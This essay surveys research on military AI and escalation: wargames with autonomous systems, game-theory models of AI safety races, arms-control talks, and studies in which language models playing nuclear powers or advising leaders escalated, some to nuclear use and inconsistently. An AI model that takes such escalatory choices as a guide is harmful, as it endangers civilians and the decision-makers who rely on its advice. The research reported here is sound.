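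1. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
2. China turned to submarine warfare and sank a Japanese cargo ship that had no crew.
3. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
4. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with people on board. These were the first deaths.
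5. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which took casualties and withdrew.

The Chinese side declared victory in the game. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

RAND concluded from a wargame that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves seems to fit a different explanation at least as well. Players treated uncrewed machines as safe to destroy and misunderstood why the other side was attacking. The decision to sink a crewed submarine did not depend on machine speed. This was also a single game in which people imagined how machines would behave, so it shows that such a sequence is conceivable but doesn't establish how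 likely it is.

In RAND's comparison of the two sides, the risk of escalation was lower when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as on the Japanese and American side, than when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement also let China set the pace of the conflict. Commanders who notice this may feel pressure to hand more decisions to machines, even if they know the danger.

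In *Speed kills!*, Altmann and Sauer imagine a machine-speed war starting between two swarms of autonomous weapons that are watching each other closely. A glint of sunlight or a software bug causes one swarm to respond to an attack that never happened, and the other swarm retaliates. The scenario resembles the 1983 false alarm, except that no one in Petrov's position is there to judge the alarm false before the weapons respond.

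Paul Scharre calls such a conflict a "flash war", after stock market flash crashes. In May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computers automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Rodriguez, summarising her interview with Scharre, notes that people in a flash war would have no way to pause the fighting.

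The comparison assumes that both militaries let machines start attacks. Automatic defences such as Aegis usually fire at incoming missiles and aircraft, so two such systems facing each other would have little to shoot at until someone attacks. In RAND's game, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous as a show of resolve, and China only watched. Swarms that could hunt ships or missile launchers would be much more dangerous. More time for testing would remove only part of that danger, because neither side could test its swarm against the other's secret software.

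### A reason to strike first

Schneider's paradox, that digital systems make a force more effective but give it more to lose, also applies to the decision to start a war. Suppose a government values peace at 100 points, a war in which it strikes first at 60, and a war in which its enemy strikes first at 40. If it believes the enemy will attack with probability q, waiting is worth 100(1 − q) + 40q. Striking first is better only if q is above two-thirds.

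Now suppose both forces depend on fragile networks. Striking first is worth 70, because it cripples the enemy, and being struck first is worth only 10. The threshold for striking first falls to one-third, although the government still prefers peace to any war. Each side can make the same calculation about the other, so each side's fear of attack gives the other more reason to fear one. A fallback that works without the network would help, because being struck first would be less disastrous.

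The threat of nuclear retaliation is the main reason to doubt that leaders would act on this calculation. Some analysts worry that AI could remove this threat by tracking mobile missile launchers from the air or nuclear-armed submarines at sea. Horowitz replies that an attacker must hit the launchers as well as find them, and that the launchers will move while the weapons are on their way. The attacker also has to destroy nearly all of them, because a missile from one surviving launcher could destroy a city. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is only 36 per cent.

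Leaders may nevertheless overestimate what new technology can do. In war games that Schneider ran, players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that the extent and duration of its effects were uncertain, but players who wanted a way out of the crisis tended to ignore this. Their overconfidence made first strikes on the enemy's nuclear arsenal more likely. The effect was greatest among people who knew little about nuclear strategy. A military that fields AI quickly and promotes its successes could encourage the same mistake.

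A conventional attack on networks can also have nuclear consequences by accident. Some countries use the same satellites and command systems for conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker that disables them to slow the enemy's tanks may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also tested how language models act as leaders or advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports tests of five models in a simulated 14-day crisis. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, the only model its developer had not trained further with human feedback, escalated most.

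*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with human experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the results changed when the researchers had the models simulate a discussion among players before choosing.

Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, and users can also change how a model behaves. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model that had little safety training. Asking it to consider ways of de-escalating before it acted reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48 per cent. But they did not measure whether the countries achieved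 their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent did not know about the replacement.

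At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Three players reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 got there twice because simulated accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

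GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in about one in six of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline made a losing position final but did not give the model less time to think, so the result is better evidence of how a player acts when facing certain defeat than of whether haste causes escalation. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, which could explain part of the gap in nuclear use.

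Models look much more cautious when researchers ask them single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended either threatening to use nuclear weapons or using them.

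Part of the gap between these results and Payne's comes from the number of decisions in each of his games, which averaged about 31 across both players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. Much of the rest of the gap may come from his rules, which rewarded winning and gave players an opponent who also escalated.

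The models' inconsistency is the more worrying finding for staff who use them as advisers. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, at least one answer recommended a nuclear option and at least one a non-nuclear option. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

Details that seem minor can also change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of a crisis and asked them to decide the tenth, changing only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In the benchmark, models chose nuclear options on average 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues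 do not call this difference bias, because countries' real nuclear policies differ.

These simulations can test how a particular model responds to a particular set-up and whether its advice is stable enough to use, but they cannot measure how often real crises would end in nuclear war. A model has no family to fear for, and its training text includes a great deal of Cold War strategy. Real leaders can also telephone the enemy, consult allies or wait for more information, options that the multiple-choice questions left out. No one has shown how much a model's recommendation would change a real leader's decision.

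### Drones and restraint

Replacing people with machines can make escalation less likely after an attack. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which some teams lost a drone and others lost a crewed aircraft. The teams that lost a drone tended to respond with less force.

Two real cases fit this pattern. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Six months later, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. About a week after that, following further attacks and protests, the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general. Two cases cannot isolate the effect of a human death, but Trump himself cited the absence of one as a reason for restraint in the first.

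The same restraint may make governments more willing to send drones into dangerous places and to shoot down other countries' drones. Suppose an incident involving a crewed aircraft has a 6 per cent chance of starting a larger conflict and one involving a drone has a 2 per cent chance. If replacing crewed aircraft with drones increases the number of incidents from 10 to 40, the expected number of larger conflicts rises from 0.6 to 0.8, even though each incident is less likely to start one.

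### How much the pace matters

People escalate even without AI. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot without approval from Moscow. In Tao's experiment, three people without an AI adviser launched nuclear weapons despite having little evidence of an attack.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found no sign that a rival's AI makes experienced people more aggressive. The 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, responded to a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers. Some knew how much AI the rival had and others did not. The two groups' initial responses did not differ significantly, and over 60 per cent of players in each group combined different kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military measures.

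With so few players, the experiment could have missed a large effect. If the groups were about equal in size, it could reliably have detected only a gap as large as 30 per cent of one group choosing an option versus 80 per cent of the other. It also varied what players knew about the rival's AI and did not test how they behaved when relying on AI themselves. Some players did worry that the rival's automated warning system would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack.

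Horowitz makes the most direct argument about pace. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, until experience teaches them what it can do. The danger to stability is greatest in the early period of overconfidence. If militaries field many systems quickly, operators could be overconfident in many of them at once, before learning their limits. Too little trust can also be dangerous, because leaders who distrust a good system may ignore its evidence that an alarm is false.

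Faster technological progress could reduce the risk by making systems more reliable. Very slow progress could also reduce it, because militaries would see that the systems were not ready. Horowitz thinks the worst case lies between the two, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults, as happened with Oko.

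## Whether rivals can keep safety rules while competing

A government that spends an extra year testing a weapon may fall behind a rival that does not. Safety rules would remove this worry if every side kept them, but each side might gain by breaking them in secret. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out when competitors neglect safety, and diplomats have spent more than a decade trying to agree on rules for autonomous weapons.

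### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds its AI.
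4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams compete, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. A team with a safety level of 0.8 considers lowering it by 0.01. That would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so the team would gain 0.008. But it would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore cuts safety, and its rival does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the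 loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The result changes if teams know more. In the formulas below, x is a team's own capability, Δ is the leader's advantage over the second team, and safety cannot exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Only their own | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − µn / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ / [(n + 1)µⁿ] |
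| Everyone's | Δ / e | 1 − µ / [e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

When every team's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. If the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team has 0.6 and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. At any higher level, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If e were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 per cent.

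For two teams, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What teams know | e = 1, µ = 1 | Less enmity (e = 0.5, µ = 1) | Capability matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row. More competitors usually make it more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 50 per cent in the first column rises to 80 per cent. The race is always safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Spying on a rival can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters.

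### Luck, secrecy and the loser's mistakes

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Two states compete, and the first wins with probability exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)], where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.2 in k wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10.

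Less decisive races, in which luck matters more, are usually safer because states have less reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States later went ahead with its first test even though some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

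Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. States that learn they are far apart can both relax, but states that learn they are close have a strong reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in decisive races, where luck matters little. In their main example, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition when m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6.

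The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with 40 in the United States. This is good evidence that secrecy can speed up an arms build-up, but the missile counts don't show how safely either country built its missiles.

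Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Each state receives only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. In the example with two equally ignorant teams, full enmity and no luck, if both sides' safety counted equally towards the risk of disaster, each side would halve its safety to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

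*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is very high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

People also respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered. These results give rivals some reason to reassure each other, but they come from a game and may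 not apply to defence ministries.

### Where the models fit military AI badly

Competition in military AI rarely has a single winner. Russia and Ukraine both have guided drones, and each keeps copying or countering the other's improvements. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting on safety in a race to build a next-generation fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because coming second would do a state little harm. Most military uses of AI look more like a better tank than the first atomic bomb. But a government that believes AI will bring a lasting lead may still take the risks of a race with a single winner.

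Another assumption in the models is that more safety always means less speed. Testing takes time, but commanders may adopt a tested system sooner because they trust it. Some precautions add almost no delay, such as the button that stops a drone boat from obeying accidental commands.

A third assumption of the models is that a disaster hurts everyone equally. Most military failures hurt the side that uses the faulty system, or civilians near its target. The Mark 14 torpedo's faults protected Japanese ships, so the US Navy had a strong reason to fix them. The models apply better when one side's accident could start a war that neither side wants.

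Finally, the models describe one race, but real rivals compete for decades. Rivals can therefore reward restraint and punish cheating, which makes cooperation easier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing to build AI with general human-level abilities makes a rival more likely to race, so racing can be a bad choice even for a selfish state. Supporters of racing instead treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper's argument is weaker if the rival would race anyway.

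### A rule the United States set for itself

States sometimes adopt safety rules without any promise from their rivals. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive also requires realistic testing and legal review.

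The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A ship's defence against fast drones may need less human involvement than a munition that circles over a city looking for a target. This flexibility makes the rule easier to keep in very different situations, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to tell when someone has broken the rule.

The 2023 version of the directive was still the basis of American policy in May 2026. Two months later, Tan (2026) called for an update to its definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive is Pentagon policy, not a treaty, so the United States can loosen it without another country's consent.

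### Voluntary declarations

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States proposed principles, based largely on Pentagon policy, that became the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues, but Russia and China were not among them. One provision calls on states to train people to understand the limits of military AI and to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and no inspectors check whether its endorsers follow it.

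China did join the United States in a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments can keep that promise without giving up much, because few leaders want to hand such a decision to a machine. But the statement set no limit on how far AI may shape the warnings and advice leaders receive, and it created no way to check whether either country complies.

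The United States then became less willing to sign general principles. It had endorsed the document from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI (REAIM) in Seoul, but refused to endorse the one from the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that China also refused. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed at the time. The declaration's 20 principles included human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

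More countries endorsed it later. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing countries, including Ukraine and Pakistan but not Russia, India or Israel. Ukraine's endorsement shows that a country can support such principles while fighting for its survival, though the text is non-binding and required little of it.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* explains the American refusal as an effort to keep a lead in military AI and avoid writing rules with China. That is an analyst's interpretation, not an official explanation. Some other countries hesitated because of tensions between the United States and its European allies. In comments carried by Dawn, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do, which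 he called a "prisoner's dilemma".

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a resulting treaty would exclude most decision-support software, including a system like Maven when a person approves each strike.

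From 2024 a group of government experts worked on a draft of what an agreement might contain. By September 2026 more than 70 countries supported negotiating on the basis of this work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that members negotiate a draft treaty by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries wanted to finish a year earlier, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

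The members met to decide in November 2026, at a review conference that ran past its last day into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold described the final bargaining over the text:

1. Supporters of a treaty first gave up a commitment to a binding protocol and accepted "an instrument" that could mix binding and non-binding parts.
2. At about 2 a.m. the draft still told members to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions.
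3. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions.
4. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group will therefore continue its work in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

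Thöni is right that the members have agreed to produce a text, which is more than another round of open-ended discussion. But Russia and the United States can still stop it from becoming law, and two years is a long time when the weapons change every few weeks.

### Reasons for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Those laws already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain. A treaty could add that a person must understand and control how a weapon makes those distinctions. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urges states to start negotiations now. Supporters fear that armies will build their plans around these weapons before any rules exist.

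According to the Lieber Institute, the United States makes three main arguments in reply: existing law already demands human judgement where it matters most, a fixed standard of control could weaken a force against enemies who ignore it, and the people who design, approve or use a weapon remain responsible for what it does. In March 2026 American diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Russia also says existing law is enough, and wants any discussion to take account of states' defence interests.

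The American argument about enemies who cheat is strongest for rules that slow weapons in combat. A side whose defences must wait for a person could lose ships to an enemy whose missiles do not. The argument is much weaker for rules that require testing or training, because a force doesn't usually gain from using weapons it doesn't understand.

The argument about responsibility is incomplete because punishing a commander after a mistaken strike may discourage carelessness, but it cannot give an overworked analyst more time. The Lieber Institute article accepts that the flexible American standard has practical advantages, but also recommends minimum rules for reviews and stricter control of the riskiest functions.

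American officials have also argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not address the dangers of faulty algorithms in other military systems. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that they preferred broader, non-binding principles for this reason. They had a good point about scope, since many of the worst dangers involve targeting software that leaves the final decision to a person. But the declaration that the United States refused to sign in February 2026 was also non-binding and covered military AI more broadly.

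### Rules that serve the side that keeps them

A rule can last without inspectors if each side is better off keeping it, whatever its rival does. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to test a weapon. A country that skips the test would cause accidents that take 5 points from itself and 10 from its rival. The table shows one country's total loss when the test is cheap and when it is expensive.

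| Country's choice | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, at a cost of 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Tests, at a cost of 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Skips the test | 5 | 15 |

A country that skips the test does itself 5 points of harm. If running the test sets it back less than that, say 3 points, it should run the test whatever its rival does. If the test sets it back 8 points, the country is 3 points better off skipping it, and so is its rival. Both then lose 15 points, when each could have lost only 8. Cheaper and faster tests could therefore turn a rule that needs inspectors into one that countries keep for their own benefit.

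Testing standards are good candidates for this kind of rule because most weapon faults hurt the force that owns the weapon. Rivals could agree on general methods, such as testing with jamming and decoys, while keeping the details and their results secret. Training against over-reliance on AI also mainly helps the side that does it. A military would want officers who resist wrong AI advice as well as the West Point cadets did, even if its enemies didn't train theirs.

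Safety rules that serve a country may still not suit the people who run its programmes. An office that delays a system faces the consequences immediately, while a missed fault harms soldiers later, perhaps under a different government. The Pentagon cut its independent testing office even though the United States would suffer most from untested American weapons. An international standard could help by giving officials, legislators and allies something to cite when a department wants to skip a step, although it cannot make a government listen to them.

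Incident hotlines benefit both rivals, but both must agree to set them up. The United States and the Soviet Union established one in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for their navies that included regular meetings about dangerous encounters. A similar arrangement for AI could let a country quickly tell its rival that a drone had malfunctioned. In 2022, India took two days to admit that it had launched a missile by accident, and a delay that long could be too long in a crisis.

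A hotline is useless if nobody answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. A country could also order an attack and then blame a machine, so the other side would want evidence, such as a record of the commands sent to a drone. States could agree in peacetime on which records to keep and how to share them after an accident.

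### Rules that need checking

Some safety rules would hurt a country more than they protect it, so it would have a reason to cheat. One example is requiring a person to approve every attack when the enemy's weapons react in seconds. Limits on how many autonomous weapons a military has, or how quickly it fields them, create the same incentive. A country that keeps these rules needs a way to know that its rival does too.

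Checking does not have to catch every violation to deter cheating. In the example where testing costs 8, a country that secretly skips the test for one year saves 3. If its rival finds out and skips its own test the following year, each country's cost that year rises from 8 to 15, so the cheat loses 7. If the two years matter equally, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above about 43 per cent (three-sevenths).

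Safety rules may be hard to verify when they apply to software. Inspectors can count missiles, but two identical drones may differ only in a setting that decides whether the pilot must approve an attack, and an operator could change that setting after the inspectors leave. Reading the code would reveal more, but it would also show a rival how to deceive the weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that learning a rival is close behind can make a decisive race more dangerous. States might find it easier to leave the code alone and check things that are large and visible, such as the number of launchers at a base or whether a weapon is deployed near a border.

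Rivals could also bargain over restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites under a treaty that offers members help with peaceful nuclear technology. But when the rewards of leading are high, the deal works only for some sizes of gap between the two countries. Another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, suggests that a country that is behind usually waits until it catches up to use a risky technology, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. A deal would matter most with a capable and very hostile rival, but it would also be hardest to reach with one.

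Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, without the countries that oppose it. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Those treaties still changed what many armies buy and use. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.
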